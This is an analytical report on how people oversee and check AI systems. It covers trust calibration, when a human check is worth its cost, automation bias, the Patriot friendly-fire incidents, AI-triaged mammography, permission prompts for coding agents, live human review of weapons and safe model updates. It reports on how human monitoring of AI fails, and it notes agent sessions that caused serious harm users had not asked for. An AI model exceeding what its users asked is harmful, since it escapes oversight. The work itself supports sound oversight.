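An operator can compare a system's judgement with her own only in the cases she looks at, and in many jobs she can look at only a few. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The nurse with thirty patients and a ranking she cannot fully check has the same problem on a smaller scale. She has to choose which outputs to check, and the hospital has to decide whether the rest are safe enough to use unchecked.

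### What calibrated trust requires

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe how well trust matches a system's reliability by three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity.

In its narrower sense, calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities leads to overreliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for instance, did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to underreliance, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

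Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of the system's ability. A nurse's trust in the ranking has poor resolution if it is almost the same for two groups of patients even though the ranking is much worse for one of them.

Trust can be specific in two ways. With high functional specificity, a user trusts some of the software's functions more than others, so she may rely on it to notice a rising breathing rate but not to recognise a faulty sensor. With high temporal specificity, her trust also follows changes from one moment to the next, and drops when the software stops using an oxygen reading.

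A single accuracy figure supports only the first property, and only on average. Suppose the adaptive ward software ranks 98% of patients correctly, and the nurse expects exactly that. One patient in ten takes beta-blockers, and the software misranks 11% of them but only 1% of everyone else. Her trust is right on average, but too high for patients on beta-blockers and slightly too low for the rest. She also can't use the figure to judge tonight's sensors, and it counts a harmless swap between eighth and ninth place the same as a failure to notice the sickest patient.

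New teams seldom start with the right level of trust in a system, even on average. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, conclude from earlier research that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people overestimate them at first, whereas trust in human teams tends to grow. If nurses' trust in a hospital's new system falls in the first months, that doesn't necessarily mean something has gone wrong.

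### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the output is wrong in a particular case, H the harm of acting on a wrong output, and C the cost of a check, with harm and cost in the same unit. An operator who accepts the output without checking has an expected loss of p × H. If she checks, and the check catches every error in time to correct it, she loses only C. She should therefore check when

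p × H > C, or equivalently, when p > C/H.

Suppose a check takes the nurse 3 minutes, and the hospital would give up 100 minutes of nursing time to prevent one wrong ranking. The 100-minute figure is a value judgement and can't be calculated. With these figures, a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 3%. The nurse would check nobody if she used the overall error rate of 2%, but she would check all the patients on beta-blockers, and only them, if she used the separate rates for the two groups. The table compares these policies in minutes per 1,000 patients.

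| Policy | Checking time | Harm from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Check everybody | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Check patients on beta-blockers | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |

The harm from an error also varies between patients. If an error could kill a patient within the hour, the hospital might put the harm at 5,000 minutes, and then even a 0.1% chance of error justifies a check.

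Real checks miss errors, and sometimes they introduce new ones. Let d be the share of errors that a check catches, f the chance that it leads the operator to overturn a correct output, and F the harm when she does. The rule becomes

p × d × H > C + (1 − p) × f × F.

If the nurse catches half the errors and never overturns a correct ranking, the threshold rises from 3% to 6%. If she also overturns 5% of correct rankings, and each of those mistakes wastes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to about 8%. Patients on beta-blockers still qualify, but by a smaller margin.

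The share of errors a clinician catches depends on what she checks. Rereading the six measurements the software used will reveal a mistake in how it combined them, but she has to go to the bedside to find out whether a measurement was wrong to begin with. A slower check can be worth the extra time if it draws on evidence the system did not have.

The rule may give her more checks than she has time to make. If she has ten minutes and each check takes three, she can check three patients, and should choose those with the highest p × d × H.

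If she follows the rule and checks only patients on beta-blockers, she'll never find out that the software has begun to misrank other patients. Her estimates of p come from past checks, so she also has to check a few patients picked at random from those who seem safe.

### What 300 clean checks can show

Suppose another hospital knows none of its software's error rates. Its staff check 300 randomly chosen rankings, using a method that catches every error, and find none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Software with a higher error rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When staff find no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

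Suppose only 6 of the 300 patients had very poor circulation. The same calculation with 6 in place of 300 gives an upper limit of 39% for that group. Software that misranked one in ten of these patients would still pass all six checks 53% of the time. So although the hospital has good evidence about its patients in general, it has very little about those whose oxygen readings are most likely to cause errors.

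| Clean checks | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 6 | 39% |

These limits hold only if the checks catch every error. If the staff catch only half the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 2%, not 1%.

To bring the limit for the poor-circulation group down to 5%, the hospital needs 59 clean checks on such patients. They are 2% of its patients, so simple random sampling would take about 2,950 checks to collect that many. Stratified sampling, in which the hospital divides patients into groups in advance and samples each group separately, would take only the 59. When the hospital calculates an overall error rate, it must weight each group by its real share of patients, or the rare group will count for too much. It can stratify only by features that somebody suspects matter, which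 is another reason to keep some of the sample purely random.

A change of method weakens the evidence from earlier checks. If the software switches to a new model after the 280th check, only 20 checks describe the model now in use, and the upper limit for that model alone is 14%. The other 280 still provide some evidence, since the two models may use the same inputs and make many of the same mistakes, but how much they count is a judgement about how similar the models are. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest: how well the system has done (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it to do (purpose). After a switch, an operator has little information about performance and has to rely more on the other two.

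If the software introduced a new model every week and staff could check only 20 patients a week, no model would get below the 14% limit. But the ward software switches among a few fixed models, so staff can add up the checks for each model over many weeks, as long as the log records which model ranked each patient.

Sampling lets the nurse estimate how often the system errs, but it doesn't show whether the system has erred about the patient in front of her. An input-quality alarm helps by flagging missing readings, weak signals, and patients unlike those in the tests. She raises her estimate of p for the patients it flags and directs her checks to them. The alarm doesn't catch a wrong reading that the system accepts as valid, such as the one on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951.

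An independent source can catch errors in an input. Comparing a sensor's reading with one from a second sensor or with a blood test might expose nine errors in ten, but only if the two sources fail for different reasons. Two programs that read the same slipped sensor clip will agree on a wrong answer.

### Why people miss rare errors

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but people check less well when a system seldom fails. Researchers distinguish two problems, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is paying too little attention to a system because it usually works, particularly when other tasks compete for attention. A complacent nurse, for example, never looks at the oxygen clip. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. It can affect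 someone who is paying attention, such as a nurse who sees that the patient at the top of the list is sitting up and chatting but calls the doctor anyway.

Hiring people who are suspicious of automation may not improve monitoring. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system's abilities, though they say the idea needs more research.

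Errors are harder to spot simply because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for checking a system's output, cutting the system's error rate from 10% to 1% makes each check less necessary but also less effective. An organisation that measured its reviewers' catch rate on a poor early version of the system can't assume that they still catch the same share of errors.

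People can also defer to a system without realising it. In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), 50 specialists in causal analysis worked through a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. They chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

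Nobody in this experiment made a mistake by agreeing, since both options were reasonable. But a hospital or ministry that relies on an expert for a second opinion would have received the coin's result again instead of an independent judgment. Asking reviewers whether the system influenced them would not have revealed this.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and it can launch missiles automatically or on an operator's decision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

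On 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot unit's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The display showed it coming straight at the crew. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no friendly reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

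The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The unit's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

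The next day, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking the aircraft, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined these incidents in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It judged Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi ballistic missiles, nine of which the system engaged. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, where about 60 Patriot units could observe them, so friendly aircraft were observed perhaps millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare failure was likely to occur at least once. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs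 less than once in a million observations, testers would need about three million observations without a failure.

The task force also criticised the Army for running the system largely automatically. That way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks, but the crews in Iraq faced a few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

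John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for much of its history, investigated the human side after the war. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes a general's concern that crews spent almost the whole day bored and then had a minute of panic. He blames designers for automating functions without considering what was left for the operators to do, and the Army for training crews in routines when the job required expert judgement. He also writes that earlier tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft.

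In the Tornado case, a person made the final decision, but the crew had one minute to decide and no independent source to check the screen against. They had learned to trust the classification, and the silent transponder seemed to confirm it.

### Giving the checks to the riskiest scans

A Swedish breast-screening trial shows how a system can direct human checks without removing them. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. In the trial, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, half of about 106,000 women had this standard reading. For the other half, an AI system scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans, and two read the highest-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

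Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. The remaining cancers, called interval cancers, were found between screenings. They matter most for judging the scheme because they include those that a single reader might have missed. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that the new scheme was not substantially worse. In interim results, the scheme had reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

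The trial applied the checking rule on a large scale, using the AI's risk score to judge where a second reading would be useful. This was safer because every scan still had at least one human reader, and the follow-up of interval cancers could reveal errors that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. The trial can't separate the benefit of assigning readers by risk from the benefit of the AI's marks on the scans. It also tested only one AI system in one country, so a clinic with different machines or patients would need its own evidence.

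### How people supervise coding agents

Many programmers have had to set their own level of reliance on AI agents, and the company behind one agent has published data on how they do it. Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each action by default, but users could let it act without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions' experience approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between the user's messages.)

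Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, and experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who came to distrust the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. The data don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Of the reasons Anthropic identified for interrupting, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

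People were less involved in more complex work. On the service that other companies use to build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in highly complex ones. Claude Code partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Both sets of figures rely on the company's own model to classify the sessions.

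Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a direct test of how well people check individual actions. 1,053 paid testers used the agent in an artificial environment, and partway through, a permission prompt asked each of them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

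Under the checking rule, a check that catches 13.6% of errors is worth making only if the probability of error is more than seven times what would justify a perfect check requiring the same effort. Clicking takes very little effort, which may be why people keep doing it.

Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the software let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the software let through seem to have been harder for people too.

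The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they didn't know the study was about dangerous commands. A programmer with a real database might read more carefully. In real use, people approved 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are for safe commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping.

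The same users who rejected 3% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, which suggests that reviewing plans is a better use of human attention. Some of those rejections must have been changes of mind rather than caught errors, but a plan is a single decision about something the user understands and cares about, unlike a hundred separate commands.

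### Whether a system may decide without live human review

Some people would require a person to review each serious decision before it takes effect. Others would allow a system to decide by itself if people have tested it and limited its use in advance. The debate is most developed over weapons. In 2013, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

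Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that humans should be required to verify lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. On this view, AI systems misidentify objects and generate false warnings, and these errors spread through later decisions when people trust the systems more than test results justify. A person who knows the situation can notice something that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. Review also slows decisions, which may itself be valuable in a crisis.

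Wood, in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), replies that people need not exercise control at the moment of action. Commanders can decide in advance where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target. The weapon then carries out their will, and they remain responsible for the result even if nobody can recall the weapon. Wood compares it with a thermostat, which adjusts a room's temperature by itself but remains under the control of whoever set it. He also points out that a person with a button may understand too little about the system or the situation to exercise real control. Demanding live control of every system can therefore amount to a ban on autonomous systems.

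Wood develops the comparison with a smart thermostat that learns to suit its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood concludes that the thermostat was under control and the owner failed to think of the colleague. That fairly assigns blame but doesn't protect the colleague, whereas a person in the room might have noticed him shivering. People can therefore remain responsible for a system without reviewing its decisions live, but whether it is safe without that review depends on how much the people who set its limits could foresee.

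Both positions are harder to defend when decisions must be made quickly. At a conference, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, a company that sells counter-drone weapons, said that people should start in the loop of such systems and eventually move out of it (Barrett, 2026, *'It's not science fiction'*). He has an interest in that outcome, but he is right that a defender facing a mass of drones may have only seconds. Supporters of live review can answer that if nobody has time to judge, the system should not make decisions of that kind at all, and that answer is strong where a mistake would kill civilians.

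The Patriot case doesn't clearly favor either human review or limits set in advance. A person reviewed the decision to fire, and the Tornado's crew still died. The limits also failed, because the criteria for a hostile missile were too broad for the war in which the Army used them. Nothing suggests the result would have been better if the Army had removed the operators and kept the criteria.

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that an approver can find out. Live review is worth requiring if reviewers have time, see evidence that the system did not use, and catch a good share of planted errors. If they catch 5% after an hour of reviewing, the requirement gives false comfort and may lead people to neglect other safeguards. Anthropic argued in February that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively instead of requiring them to approve every action. When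 it made automated checking the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

When no one reviews decisions live, the other safeguards have to be stronger. Testing has to cover rare groups and the conditions in which people will use the system. Something outside the system has to enforce its limits. Someone has to check a sample of its decisions afterwards and be able to stop it, and the system has to be retested whenever its method changes. The case for a live reviewer is strongest where a single mistake would be grave and irreversible, because checking afterwards is too late for the victim, provided the reviewer has a real chance of catching the mistake.

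The ward software can reasonably page the doctor without asking the nurse first, because a needless page wastes a few minutes and the doctor examines the patient before any treatment. A patient whom the software wrongly ranks near the bottom is in more danger. Requiring the nurse to approve every page would not help him, because the software would not page anyone about him. He depends on the random checks, the alarm for a weak oxygen signal, and a nurse who still walks round the ward.

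## Keeping understanding accurate when the system changes

A nurse who still walks round the ward may eventually notice new kinds of errors in the ranking. By then she may have relied for weeks on a mental model that was accurate when she learned it but no longer is.

People's mental models of a system can become inaccurate for four reasons. The supplier may release a new version. The system may keep learning while in use, so it changes without a release date and perhaps without anyone knowing. The software may stay the same while its inputs or surroundings change, for example when a laboratory buys a new analyser or a hospital opens a stroke unit and sicker patients arrive. Finally, people may forget what they learned, leave for other jobs or lose the skill they use to check the system.

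A test that detects one of these changes can miss another. Running two versions of the software on the same old cases shows what a release changed, but not the effect of a new analyser, because both versions use readings from the old analyser.

### A better version and a worse team

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a developer improves a system whose errors people have already learned. In its example, a doctor uses a tool that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge. The tool is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy to 98% but, without her knowing, introduces errors on elderly patients.

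Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 patients. The old version of the system is right about 950 of them, and she knows its weaknesses well enough to catch all 50 errors. The new version is right about 980, but 15 of its 20 errors involve the kinds of patients for whom she has learned to trust it.

| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version right | 935 | 45 | 980 |
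| New version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The system makes 30 fewer errors than before, but the doctor and the system together now make at least 15, where they made none with the old version. They will make more if she keeps overriding the system on the 45 patients it now gets right and some of her own decisions are wrong.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 935/950, or 98.4%. A score of 100% means that the update introduced no new errors. The score can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, since an update from 95% to 98% could introduce anywhere from 0 to 20 new errors per 1,000 patients. A supplier who announces only the accuracy figures therefore leaves out what an experienced user most needs to know. The number of new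 errors, 15 in this case, is also easier to interpret than a score of 98.4%, which sounds harmless.

Whether the update harms the team depends on how well the doctor knew the old version. If she had caught only half of its errors, she would have missed 25 before the update and 17 or 18 after it, so the team would have improved. In this example, the update does harm only if she used to catch more than two thirds of the errors. The better a hospital has trained its staff, therefore, the more reason it has to ask for the score.

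Going back to the old version can also cause problems, because it would bring back 45 errors that the doctor no longer expects once she has adjusted to the new one. The score for that change is 935/980, or 95.4%. The adaptive ward software switches between a few fixed models, so the hospital can calculate the score for every switch in advance, in both directions.

The score gives every new error the same weight. But an error does little harm if the nurse always checks that group of patients, and may reach the patient if she never does. Bansal and colleagues define a stricter test for a single user, in which an update passes if it introduces no errors in the cases where that user trusts the system. Suppliers with thousands of users can seldom apply this test, but a ward whose nurses have all had the same training could come close to doing so.

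### The update experiment

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues used the Marvin game, in which players accept an AI's recommendations or pay to work out the answer. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop version of the paper, describes the set-up. Each player judged 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at the 75th. For one group of players, Marvin still made errors on the same kind of object. For another, it made errors on only some of those objects, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For the remaining group, Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously judged correctly.

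Players whose Marvin improved but made new errors earned less than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn its errors. Players whose Marvin improved without making new errors earned more.

The payments in the game made this result likely. For a player who already knew Marvin's errors perfectly, the extra accuracy was worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, while accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents. The experiment shows that a more accurate system can make a team perform worse, but not how often this happens in jobs where accuracy brings a larger reward.

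The researchers also checked whether ordinary retraining introduces new errors. They trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for the older model and 5,000 for the newer. The newer model was always better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. In the worst pair, which predicted deaths in hospital, the newer model was wrong on 60% of the cases that the older one had got right. A model trained on 200 examples is much cruder than most commercial products, and some of its right answers are probably luck, so commercial updates may well do better, but buyers can't assume that they do.

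### Training a model to avoid new errors

Developers normally train a model to minimise a loss, a penalty that is largest when the model is confident and wrong. The usual loss takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that does:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

The developer chooses λ. When λ is 0, the model is trained in the ordinary way. When it is 1, an error on a case the old version got right is penalized twice as heavily as the same error on a case the old version got wrong. A higher value produces fewer new errors, but training then puts relatively less weight on correcting the old ones.

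The researchers also tried training the new model to copy the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only where the old model was right. Both methods did worse than the penalty for new errors on all three prediction tasks, because the old model's probabilities were not very good. With the penalty, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, though the last gains in compatibility reduced accuracy considerably.

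This work seems to have had little direct follow-up. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to each user to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. The benefit varied widely, and some variants made the trade-off worse on average. The "users" included categories such as husbands and wives, so the results don't show how people at work respond to an update. The evidence about people still comes mainly from the Marvin game.

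A hospital could retrain the doctor instead of changing the model, but Bansal and colleagues point out that developers may release updates too often for this, and that nobody may be able to describe the changes in terms a person can use. She would learn slowly from experience alone. With 15 new errors in 1,000 patients, a doctor who has to see five of them to recognise the pattern will treat more than 300 patients first, and she'll learn of each error only when a patient returns or fails to return.

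But a low score doesn't justify keeping an inferior version forever. Once the doctor has learned which errors the new version makes, she has 20 to catch instead of 50. The hospital should weigh the harm during the changeover against that lasting benefit, and can reduce the harm by warning her.

### Records that outlast their meaning

A new version arrives on a particular day, but in long-running work, people and AI agents can lose their shared understanding without any change to the software. Suppose the ward software also follows written instructions. During a flu outbreak in January, the ward manager adds an instruction to give priority to patients with breathing problems. In April the outbreak is over, but the software still applies the instruction because it is still in the file. A nurse who started in March may think it is permanent.

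*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, Microsoft Research, November 2026) uses the term "coordination continuity" for how well collaborators maintain a workable basis for acting together as the work progresses. The paper distinguishes a record, such as a goal or plan, from its current status. For example, a goal may be current or historical, and team members may accept or oppose it. An agent can retrieve the record without having any way to tell its status.

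The paper describes the work as a cycle:

1. **Build.** People and agents establish enough common understanding to act.
2. **Act.** They do the work, which changes the situation.
3. **Drift.** Their interpretations of the goals and plans diverge.
4. **Rebuild.** They restore enough common understanding for the next step.

The steps can overlap. Some drift is useful because specialists should see things differently, but drift does harm when people expect incompatible things from each other. Lindley and colleagues developed these ideas partly from three settings.

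| Setting | Evidence | How understanding broke down |
|---|---|---|
| A small scientific team working with biological data | Interviews, five observed sessions and some chat transcripts, with a focus on four people, March to June 2026 | People settled questions in conversation round the screen, but much of the reasoning never reached the agent's files. Colleagues who took over the work got the code without the reasons for it |
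| A machine-learning research team | A workshop, interviews with seven people and a survey, February to June 2026 | Members thought they had the same objective but differed about priorities, often without noticing until the next meeting. The reasons for decisions disappeared when people forgot them or left |
| The researchers' own shared workspace | Their notes, files and 186 meeting transcripts, March to October 2026 | The written goals stayed the same while the team's thinking moved on, and the agents consulted the written goals first |

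The scientific team had a good way of exposing disagreements before an analysis began. Its agent asked structured questions one at a time, and the team discussed the answers. Three people gave three different answers to one question. Without that question, each might have continued with a different plan.

Storing more information doesn't solve the problem by itself. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others, which found that context files made agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful. Lindley and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for important decisions, and rebuilding understanding when an action depends on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. A handover between shifts is one example.

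There is little evidence for this advice. The researchers used the three settings to develop their framework, not to test it, and nobody has yet shown that teams who follow it do better. The teams were small, one was the researchers' own, and all did office or laboratory work with software agents. The researchers also used AI to help analyse the interviews. A hospital can still adopt the easiest part of the idea at little risk by giving every standing instruction a reason, a named owner and an expiry date.

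### Planned changes to medical AI

US regulators have a procedure for approving some changes to medical AI in advance. When Healthcare Dive reported on it in December 2024, all AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning they did not learn in use. Their suppliers might still want to retrain them, and under the ordinary rules a significant change can require a new application to the FDA.

A supplier can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. For example, the supplier of the ward software might plan to retrain it each year on data from recent patients, and commit to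 releasing the new version only if it detects at least as many deteriorating patients as the previous one. The agency issued this guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), after a first version in December 2024.

Once FDA has authorised a plan, the supplier can make the listed changes without another application, but only in the way the plan specifies. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the supplier needs a new application if a change is not in the plan or fails the plan's tests. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on section 515C of US device law, which provides for such plans.

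Suppliers should also tell users about the plan. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), which covers the December 2024 version of the guidance, suppliers should state on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. When they make changes, they should update the label to describe what they changed, how they changed it and how they will inform users, for instance through new instructions. The 2025 version also covers how to inform users about updates.

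This is useful, but a supplier could describe a change accurately without identifying the patients for whom the new version makes new errors. An update can also pass a test of overall accuracy while introducing the 15 errors that misled the doctor. A buyer can ask whether the plan limits new errors and which groups of patients the supplier checked for them.

Most makers of AI devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) between 2023 and 2025, according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Regulators are still extending the approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt it, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate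 devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale (FDA, 2026).

### Whether people lose the skill to check

An operator decides whether to override a system partly by how good she thinks her judgement is. If her skill declines without her noticing, she may override the system in cases where her judgement used to be better, and her checks will catch fewer errors.

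The best-known evidence of such a decline in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The difference persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

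Something other than AI could have caused the fall. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study had no figures for how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Those times could have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

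The patients also differed between the two periods, but not every difference would help explain the result. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. But the rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which would happen if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination.

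A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
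|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate in the last period was not significantly different from their rate in the first, and the two were almost the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. But three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

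The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose system fails for one night, and the Norwegian result to a hospital that gives the system up. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected an increase in missed polyps of that size.

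Longer use may not erode skill either. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors, in which those with high detection rates kept improving at examinations without AI and the others showed no significant change. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI than with it. It suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so those examined with AI may have differed from those examined without it in ways that the researchers' matching missed.

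*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. That justifies monitoring how well people work without the system, but not assuming that they are getting worse. Regular days without AI could harm patients, since the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about 8 percentage points fewer examinations before they had it. Testing people on recorded cases avoids that risk. On the ward, nurses could occasionally rank a set of past patients by hand, and a supervisor could compare their rankings with what happened to those patients.

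### A procedure for changes

Before a new version goes into use, the hospital can run it on the same patients as the old one without showing staff its output. If the output is yes or no, every new error must be in a case where the versions disagree. In the example of 1,000 patients, they disagree on 60. A doctor who reviews those 60 cases once the outcomes are known will find all 15 new errors without opening the other 940 charts.

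What the hospital does next depends on the kind of change.

| Change | What to announce | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
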